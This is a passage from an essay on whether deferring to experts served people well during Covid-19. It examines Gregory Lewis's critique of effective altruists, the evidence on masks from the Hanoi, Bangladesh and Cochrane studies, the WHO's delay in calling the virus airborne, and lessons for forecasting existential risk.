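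Lewis's first complaint was that effective altruists kept rediscovering what was in the textbooks. Suppose a country has confirmed 1,000 cases and 20 deaths, an apparent death rate of 2%. If people die about two weeks after testing positive and cases double every week, those 20 deaths should be compared with the 250 cases confirmed two weeks ago, which gives a rate of 8%. If tests also find only one infection in ten, the rate among everyone infected is 0.8%. Epidemiologists call the problem of delayed deaths right censoring and the problem of missed infections imperfect ascertainment. Several effective altruists had worked these out for themselves, and Lewis thought they would have saved time by looking them up.

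He also thought them far too sure of themselves. Some had suggested that Whitty might not understand that tests miss cases, though he had been a professor of public health. Others promoted cloth masks without mentioning the one randomised trial that raised concerns. SAGE had by then released some of its papers, and Lewis judged from them that the government's advisers had been "weeks ahead" of effective altruists on the considerations that mattered.

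That judgement fits the Inquiry's later findings. SAGE had thought about second waves, hospital capacity and public behaviour before most bloggers had heard of them, but it was slow to study lockdowns and wrong about how far the UK's epidemic was behind Italy's. An adviser can know all the considerations and still weigh them badly or have one crucial number wrong. Lewis's evidence shows that the amateurs overestimated how much they could teach the advisers, but it doesn't show that the advisers' conclusion was better.

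Lewis argued that even the amateurs who were right about suppression deserved little credit, and compared them to stopped clocks. If it turned out in two years that President Trump had been right to call the cure worse than the disease, he argued, few effective altruists would praise Trump's judgement, because they thought his reasons were bad. Lewis saw a similar problem with people who attacked the British plan because patients might die in overcrowded hospitals, as if the advisers hadn't thought of that.

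Lewis's criticism seems too harsh on some people. The bed calculation is simple, but it was the main reason the plan failed, and Imperial's far more detailed model produced much the same result. The criticism is more justified for people who never asked how long a country could keep suppression going, since that was the advisers' main reason for hesitating.

### Why nobody can agree on the score

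Years later, Lewis wrote in an online comment that he still held his views on modesty but wasn't sure how well the pandemic supported them. He remembered serious mistakes by public-health experts as well. He was fairly sure that effective altruists and LessWrong's readers had done better than the general population. But the dispute about modesty depends on whether they did better than the experts, and he doubted that anyone could settle this to both sides' satisfaction. He added that he would look to the pandemic for examples if he were arguing against himself.

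Both sides are so large that anyone can pick examples that suit them. Lewis observes that the most perceptive comments on Metaculus, a forecasting website, would easily beat the worst ideas that any large rich country considered. But the government of Singapore would also easily beat the effective altruists at their most confused, when some were putting copper tape on surfaces in their offices and others were inventing procedures for sterilising groceries.

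William MacAskill's point about lucky contrarians applies here too. If 300 commentators tossed a coin to pick a side on each of ten disputed questions, about three would get at least nine right.

Comparing the outsiders' record with that of the public-health agencies requires deciding which judgments to count and how much weight to give each. The agencies put too much emphasis on washing hands and too little on airborne transmission, and Lewis guesses that the outsiders corrected this sooner. The copper tape might count in the agencies' favor, since they mostly didn't recommend it. But the agencies' mistake affected far more people, so perhaps it should count for more.

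Each side can also explain away its misses, and critics can dismiss its hits just as easily. Copper tape could have been a sensible precaution when nobody knew how the virus spread. A government that let the virus through could say that it had no way of knowing a vaccine would arrive within a year, and that countries which kept the virus out were lucky. Critics can say that the outsiders were bound to be right when a real disaster came because they always favoured the most cautious option, and that the authorities did nothing by habit and so looked wise whenever doing nothing was best.

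To judge people despite these excuses, one would need to know what they believed at the time and how strongly, but few of them wrote down probabilities. Lewis found it surprisingly hard to reconstruct what he had meant by some of his own remarks, even with the transcript, and he would expect to do worse with other people's. In some cases people also still disagree about the right answer, as they do over the 23,000 deaths.

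A fairer comparison would have chosen its forecasters in January 2020, asked them all the same questions, and recorded every answer. Recchia and colleagues did this with experts and the public from April, but nobody did it with the bloggers and the epidemiologists in the weeks when they disagreed most. Lewis adds that even a clear win for the outsiders on Covid-19 wouldn't settle whether to trust people who go against expert opinion, because they do so in many fields and should be judged by how often they are right across all of them.

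## Masks and airborne spread: official advice and expert opinion

Whether masks reduce infection and how a virus spreads are questions of fact, whereas when to lock a country down is partly a political choice. A modest person should therefore have found it easier to defer on masks and spread, but official bodies reversed their early advice on both questions, and specialists in different fields disagreed about the evidence.

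### How the advice on masks changed

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to "STOP BUYING MASKS". He wrote that masks wouldn't protect the general public, and that everyone would be at risk if health workers couldn't get them. The WHO recommended medical masks only for health workers, people with symptoms and their carers, and kept to this advice after it called the outbreak a pandemic in March.

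*Does Collective Interest or Self-Interest Motivate Mask Usage as a Preventive Measure* (van der Linden and Savoie, 2020) reports that the CDC changed its advice on 3 April to recommend cloth face coverings in public places where people couldn't easily keep their distance. The WHO gave similar advice on 5 June for areas where the virus was spreading widely.

Ho and Huang (2021), in *Unmasking the Ethics of Public Health Messaging in a Pandemic*, describe the reasons for the early advice against public mask-wearing. Officials said there was little evidence that masks worked for the public. They also feared that hospitals would run out of masks, and that people would wear them wrongly or feel safe enough to stop washing their hands. Anthony Fauci, a US government infectious-disease adviser, acknowledged in June 2020 that the fear of shortages was one reason for the advice, though it has no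 bearing on whether a mask protects its wearer.

Suppose someone already owned a box of surgical masks in March, and thought there was a 50% chance that wearing one on the bus would help. Suppose also that officials would have discouraged buying masks 95% of the time if they believed masks were useless, and 80% of the time if they believed masks were useful but scarce. On these invented figures, the advice should lower that estimate only to about 46%. Advice that officials would probably have given anyway is weak evidence of what they believe, and it isn't a forecast of what will happen to someone who ignores it.

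He also had to choose whose officials to trust. Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea had recent experience of similar viruses, and most people there were soon wearing masks, often with official encouragement. Western agencies mostly agreed with one another that winter, but there was no worldwide consensus against masks.

### What the trials had shown by April

Greenhalgh, Schmid and colleagues (2020) summarised the evidence in *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis*, published in the BMJ on 9 April. Nobody had yet completed a trial of masks against the new virus. One review had pooled ten trials of masks against influenza and found that people in the mask groups caught it 22% less often than the others. The 95% confidence interval was wide, and the results were compatible with anything from a 49% reduction in risk to a 20% increase.

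The reviewers concluded that the ten trials "did not support a substantial effect". That was a fair description, but readers can easily mistake a lack of evidence that something works for evidence that it doesn't. The best single estimate from the trials was still a 22% reduction.

Trials can easily miss a small benefit. If 4% of people without masks catch a virus, and masks prevent one infection in ten, researchers need about 36,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Few mask trials before 2020 had more than a few thousand participants.

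Many participants also took their masks off. In a trial published in 2009, adults in Sydney were supposed to wear a mask whenever they were in the same room as a sick child. By the fifth day fewer than a third were doing so, and some parents slept in the child's room without one. Infection rates did not differ significantly between the households assigned to masks and the rest, but the adults who did wear masks had fewer infections. Greenhalgh and colleagues cite this trial as showing a benefit. But people who keep a mask on may be careful in other ways too, which is the problem random assignment is meant to solve.

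The only trial of cloth masks had a more worrying result. In *A cluster randomised trial of cloth masks compared with medical masks*, MacIntyre, Seale and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned hospital wards in Hanoi to three groups for four weeks in 2011. Staff in one group wore medical masks throughout their shifts, staff in another wore two-layer cotton masks, and a control group carried on as usual. The table shows how many developed influenza-like illness, meaning a fever and at least one respiratory symptom.

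| Group | Health workers | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Medical masks | 580 | 1 |
| Cloth masks | 569 | 13 |
| Usual practice | 458 | 3 |

The cloth group had about 13 times the rate of the medical group and 3.5 times that of the control group. The ethics board had refused to let the researchers ask anyone to go without a mask, and only two of the 458 people in the control group never wore one. Over a third of the control group used medical masks alone, and more than half alternated between medical and cloth. Without an unmasked group for comparison, the researchers couldn't tell whether cloth masks did harm, medical masks did good, or both.

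The case counts are also very small. One more case in the medical group would have brought the ratio of 13 below 7. For laboratory-confirmed infections, most of which were common colds, the differences between the three groups weren't statistically significant.

MacIntyre and colleagues compared their medical-mask group with those in two earlier trials to judge whether cloth masks had caused harm or medical masks had protected people. Neither earlier trial had shown that medical masks worked, and the rates of confirmed infection were similar. This suggests that cloth masks did some harm, though the viruses in circulation vary by place and season.

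### Lewis's caution and Greenhalgh's precaution

In his April 2020 interview, Gregory Lewis cited the Hanoi trial as an example of what effective altruists were overlooking. He slightly favoured medical masks for the public and wasn't sure that cloth ones were a bad idea. But he expected many people wouldn't clean their cloth masks and would keep pressing damp, contaminated cloth to their faces. He complained that people promoting cloth masks on Twitter didn't seem to mention the trial. He knew about the problem with its control group but still found the result concerning.

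His point about how people would really behave was good. The Hanoi staff reported washing their masks on 92% of working days, probably more often than most of the public would. Even so, *Effectiveness of Cloth Masks for Protection*, which the trial team wrote later in 2020, suggested that the masks might have done badly because staff washed them too rarely or because they became damp. But the staff wore them for whole shifts among sick patients, whereas a shopper wears one for perhaps half an hour.

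The trial's researchers were more favourable to masks for the public than Lewis was. About a week before his interview, four of them published *Should cloth masks be used by healthcare workers as a last resort* (2020) in the BMJ. It told health workers not to rely on cloth, but said that masks for everyone in households and crowded public places might make a difference where the virus was out of control and there were few other options. It also called for public guidance on fabrics and design, such as using at least three layers. Someone who deferred to the people who knew the trial best would have cautiously supported public masking.

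Greenhalgh and colleagues, whose article came out on the same day, argued from the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should sometimes act against a serious threat before the evidence is conclusive:

1. Covid-19 was killing many people, and doctors had no vaccine or proven treatment.
2. People could pass it on before they had symptoms, and perhaps half of infections happened this way.
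3. Even a small reduction in transmission could save many hospital beds.
4. Masks were cheap and would do little harm.
5. Governments should therefore encourage people to wear them without waiting for better trials.

The third step depends on how epidemics grow. If each infected person infects 1.2 others, the number of new infections grows about sixfold over ten rounds of transmission. If masks prevent a tenth of transmissions, each person infects 1.08 others and new infections only roughly double. Masks could therefore be worthwhile even if their effect is too small for most trials to detect.

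Greenhalgh and colleagues doubted that volunteers in a flu study could show how people would behave when trying to survive a pandemic. They thought the shortage of masks was a reason to make more, and to use cloth ones in the meantime.

Graham Martin and other critics replied that advocates of public masking had misapplied the precautionary principle and neglected possible harms. Greenhalgh (2020), in *Face coverings for the public*, answered that the critics were focusing on disputed trials and observational studies, and that laboratory work, modelling and case studies also counted as evidence.

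The critics were right that caution doesn't by itself favour masks, since Lewis's warning about damp cloth was also an appeal to caution. The two risks have to be compared. If cloth masks would either cut transmission by 10% or raise it by 5%, they reduce it on average as long as the chance that they help is above one in three. Someone could therefore have taken the Hanoi trial seriously and still worn a mask. Lewis's complaint that advocates should have mentioned the trial is valid either way.

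### Bangladesh and the Cochrane review

From late 2020, Jason Abaluck and colleagues ran a much larger trial in about 600 villages in rural Bangladesh, with more than 340,000 adults. They gave out free masks in half of the villages and encouraged people there to wear them. The share of people wearing masks properly rose from 13% to 42%. In the villages without the programme, 0.76% of adults had symptoms and a blood test indicating infection, compared with 0.68% in the villages with it, a reduction of about a tenth. The reduction was about 11% in villages that received surgical masks. In those that received cloth masks, the estimated reduction was smaller and compatible with no effect.

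These percentages measure the programme's effect, and most people in those villages still didn't wear masks properly. If the benefit grows in proportion to the number of wearers, going from nobody wearing a mask to everybody wearing one would cut such infections by about a third, but the trial didn't test that.

Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht reanalysed the data in 2022 and found that the two groups differed by only 20 cases, 1,106 against 1,086. The rates differed mainly because staff, who knew which villages had masks, had enrolled considerably more people in them. If the extra people were healthier than average, the infection rate in those villages would have been lower even if the masks did nothing.

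The Cochrane network, which reviews medical evidence, then updated its work on masks. *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues, 2023) now covered 78 trials of measures such as masks and handwashing, including the one from Bangladesh. In the community trials, the groups assigned to medical masks had 0.95 times as much influenza-like or Covid-like illness as those without (interval 0.84 to 1.09). For laboratory-confirmed infections, the figure was 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42).

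In a Cochrane review, Tom Jefferson and colleagues wrote that masks "probably" made little or no difference in the community. They also wrote that the effects were uncertain, because many participants hadn't worn their masks and most of the trials had a high or unclear risk of bias. Jefferson, the lead author, then told an interviewer that there was no evidence that masks made any difference, and newspaper columnists wrote that masks didn't work. In March 2023 Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called that reading inaccurate. She said the review had examined whether *promoting* masks slows the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive.

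Her interpretation fits the figures better. The interval for confirmed infections includes both a 28% reduction and a 42% increase, and the trials behind it together had about 14,000 participants, far too few to detect a 10% effect. But the review is still evidence against being certain that telling the public to wear masks would greatly reduce infections. Someone who deferred to Cochrane in 2023 should have been less sure about masks than most Western health agencies had been since the summer of 2020.

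Ratnayake (2026), in *Mechanisms Matter*, criticises a different part of the review, the comparison of medical masks with respirators, which fit tightly and filter out much smaller particles. In two of the five trials, staff in both groups had to wear their masks only during risky procedures or within a metre or two of a sick patient. That rule makes sense if the virus travels in drops that soon fall to the ground. But if it floats around the room, both groups were breathing it in unprotected for much of the day, and these trials could miss a real difference between the masks.

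In a trial in 19 Beijing hospitals, respiratory illness affected 17% of staff in medical masks, 12% of those who wore respirators only for risky procedures, and 7% of those who wore them all day. Ratnayake objects that the Cochrane review merged the two respirator groups. The differences were smaller for confirmed viral infections (3.3%, 3.3% and 2.2%, in the same order) and could be due to chance. Staff also knew which mask they had, which could have affected the symptoms they reported. But Ratnayake's general point is sound, because designing or judging such a trial requires assumptions about how the virus spreads.

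### Whether the virus was airborne

On 28 March 2020 the WHO stated as a "FACT" on social media that Covid-19 was not airborne. It said the virus spread mainly in droplets coughed or breathed out that were too heavy to hang in the air, and advised people to stay at least a metre apart and wash their hands.

On 6 July the aerosol physicist Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton, who studies how people exhale viruses, published an appeal that 239 scientists supported. They argued that the virus could travel across a room in tiny floating particles, and asked for better ventilation. Three days later the WHO said it couldn't rule this out in crowded, poorly ventilated places. In spring 2021 it said more clearly that the virus could spread this way, and that December it finally used the word "airborne" on its website.

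The dispute was partly about how large a particle can be and still float. Infection-control guidance usually set the limit at 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), while aerosol scientists put it at around 100. In still air, a small drop's falling speed increases roughly with the square of its width. A 5-micron drop takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres, a 20-micron drop about two minutes, and a 100-micron drop about six seconds. Air currents and evaporation keep many drops up for longer. Many of the drops that infection-control specialists classed as falling droplets could therefore drift well beyond a metre.

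Those specialists had evidence too. In July 2020 Michael Klompas and two colleagues pointed out that each person with Covid was infecting only two or three others, about as many as with influenza. Someone with measles, which certainly spreads through the air, can infect as many as 18. In addition, most people in close contact with a Covid patient didn't catch it.

Aerosol scientists answered that an airborne disease needn't be as contagious as measles, since tuberculosis is airborne and less contagious. They also cited outbreaks that droplets could hardly explain. Greenhalgh and colleagues had already mentioned a choir practice where 45 of the 60 people who attended fell ill.

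The two groups may also have meant different things by "airborne". In a hospital, calling a disease airborne means that staff should wear respirators and put patients in specially ventilated rooms. Respirators were scarce in March 2020, so a specialist who said the virus wasn't airborne might have meant that staff didn't need them for routine care. A member of the public who heard this would have concluded that the air in a crowded room was safe.

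### Whose field it was

A modest person would have wanted to follow the relevant experts, but it wasn't obvious who they were. She would have chosen physicists and engineers if she thought the question was how far exhaled particles travel, or doctors who trace infections in hospitals if she thought it was who catches the disease from whom. Before she could defer to either group, she had to judge for herself what kind of evidence would settle the matter.

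She could have asked what each group expected to happen outdoors. Being outside should help only a little if most infections came from large drops landing on people nearby, but a lot if the virus built up in stale air. Reports soon suggested that people caught the virus far more often indoors. This test is fairly simple, but by applying it she would already be forming her own impression.

It would also have been a mistake to treat the WHO's announcement in March as the opinion of everyone who studied the spread of disease, because an institution's advice comes from the people it consults. In 2022 the journal Nature interviewed dozens of specialists about the WHO's delay in calling the virus airborne. Some complained that the WHO had relied on a narrow group of experts, many of whom had never studied airborne transmission. When Soumya Swaminathan left her job as the WHO's chief scientist that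 year, she said the organization should have called the virus airborne much earlier.

The 239 signatures showed that many qualified scientists rejected the official position, but they weren't a measure of opinion across the whole field, since people who disagreed with the letter had no reason to sign it. Someone who couldn't tell which side was right could have given each a 50% chance and opened a window, since that does very little harm if the virus isn't airborne.

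Someone who deferred to the aerosol scientists would have been right by July 2020 at the latest, without doing any research of her own. The episode therefore shows the risk of choosing the wrong experts more than the risk of deferring to experts at all. This somewhat helps defenders of modesty like Lewis, but they still have to explain how to choose which experts to trust.

### Experts who leave their own field

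The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts in one field passing judgement on questions in another. One of his examples, in a 2019 paper of that name, is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and then claimed that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne worries that trespassers lack the other field's evidence or skills, and that success in their own field makes this hard for them to notice. He thinks they should usually be much less confident, unless they learn the new field properly or work with people who know it.

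This warning applies well to Richard Epstein, the law professor who expected about 500 American deaths. It is harder to apply to airborne spread, because Morawska, a physicist, was telling doctors how a disease spreads, but infection-control specialists were also making a claim about physics when they said how far a droplet could fly. Ballantyne points out that many questions need evidence and skills from several fields, so nearly everyone who answers them alone is trespassing.

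Two other philosophers, Levy and Savulescu (2020), took up the subject in May 2020 in *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic*. They agree that people outside a field should defer on settled science, such as the safety of vaccines, but argue that we can rely on such a consensus only because many people with different kinds of expertise have tested it. There was no consensus yet on how to respond to the coronavirus. Outsiders should still defer to epidemiologists about epidemiology, but the response also affected jobs, mental health and other illnesses, about which epidemiologists had no special knowledge. They conclude that ethicists, economists and others had a duty to question the policy while a consensus was forming.

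The pandemic was unusual because governments had to choose quickly, without a consensus, between policies that could lead to very different numbers of deaths. Economists have argued about income tax for decades, partly because the effects of a change are hard to detect, but a later government can reverse a bad tax decision.

The two philosophers may be biased towards concluding that philosophers should be heard, and their argument could also encourage people like Epstein, who was also contributing from another field. But their argument is about what people should offer to a debate, while Ballantyne's is about how confident they should be. An outsider can publish an objection for specialists to test and still think the specialists are probably right. This is the same distinction as the one between stating one's own impression and believing it.

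Greenhalgh's BMJ article is an example of people contributing usefully outside their own field. She is a professor of primary care, and her co-authors included two specialists in newborn babies and a health economist. They argued that a small and uncertain benefit could justify a cheap precaution, which is a judgment about decision-making as much as about medicine. They didn't claim to know more about viruses than virologists did.

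Governments can make it harder for a broad consensus to form. *Knowledge, Expertise and Science Advice During COVID-19* (2022) argues that governments drew mostly on biomedical experts because they treated the pandemic as purely a health emergency. As an example of what these experts can miss, it cites the decision to close schools while telling parents to work from home. It also suggests that reliance on influenza specialists may explain why some advisers at first underestimated how different Covid-19 was.

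### What carries over to existential risk

A forecaster can treat official statements about extinction as she should have treated the early advice on masks. If a ministry calls the risk negligible, she can ask whether it would have said the same if it had thought the risk was 2%. If it would have, to avoid alarming people, she has learned little about what its experts believe. She should ask the same question about a campaign group that calls the risk enormous.

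A forecaster should treat "there is no evidence that this could cause extinction" with the same care as "there is no evidence that masks work". The lack of evidence should lower her estimate more if a real danger would probably have produced evidence by now. Suppose she gives a danger a 20% chance of being real. If a real danger had a 50% chance of producing clear signs by now, their absence should lower her estimate to about 11%. If that chance was only 5%, her estimate should fall only to about 19%.

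The forecaster will have the same difficulty choosing between virologists and specialists in existential risk, since she first has to decide what the question is mostly about. Morawska, whom the authorities ignored for months, had spent years measuring the particles that people breathe out, and hundreds of other scientists supported her appeal. A forecaster who is alone in estimating 20% would have to persuade people who know the subject before she could compare herself with Morawska.

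The precautionary argument for masks applies to only some precautions against extinction. Masks were cheap, and governments could withdraw the advice if it turned out to be wrong. Precautions such as stockpiling respirators or monitoring sewage for new viruses are similarly cheap and reversible. Others, such as halting a whole technology, could cost trillions, so the case for them must be much stronger.

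The biggest difference between these disputes and disputes about extinction risk is the evidence available to settle them. Scientists ran dozens of trials of masks and still disagree about what they show. The WHO took 21 months to go from denying that the virus was airborne to calling it airborne, although new outbreaks provided new evidence throughout. Forecasters of extinction can't run trials of the event or learn from repeated cases of it. They can test parts of an argument, such as whether a filter stops a particular virus or whether a shelter could feed its occupants for a year, and specialists can settle these questions in time to be useful. But even if they settled every one, the forecaster would still have to judge how likely all the parts are to fail together.
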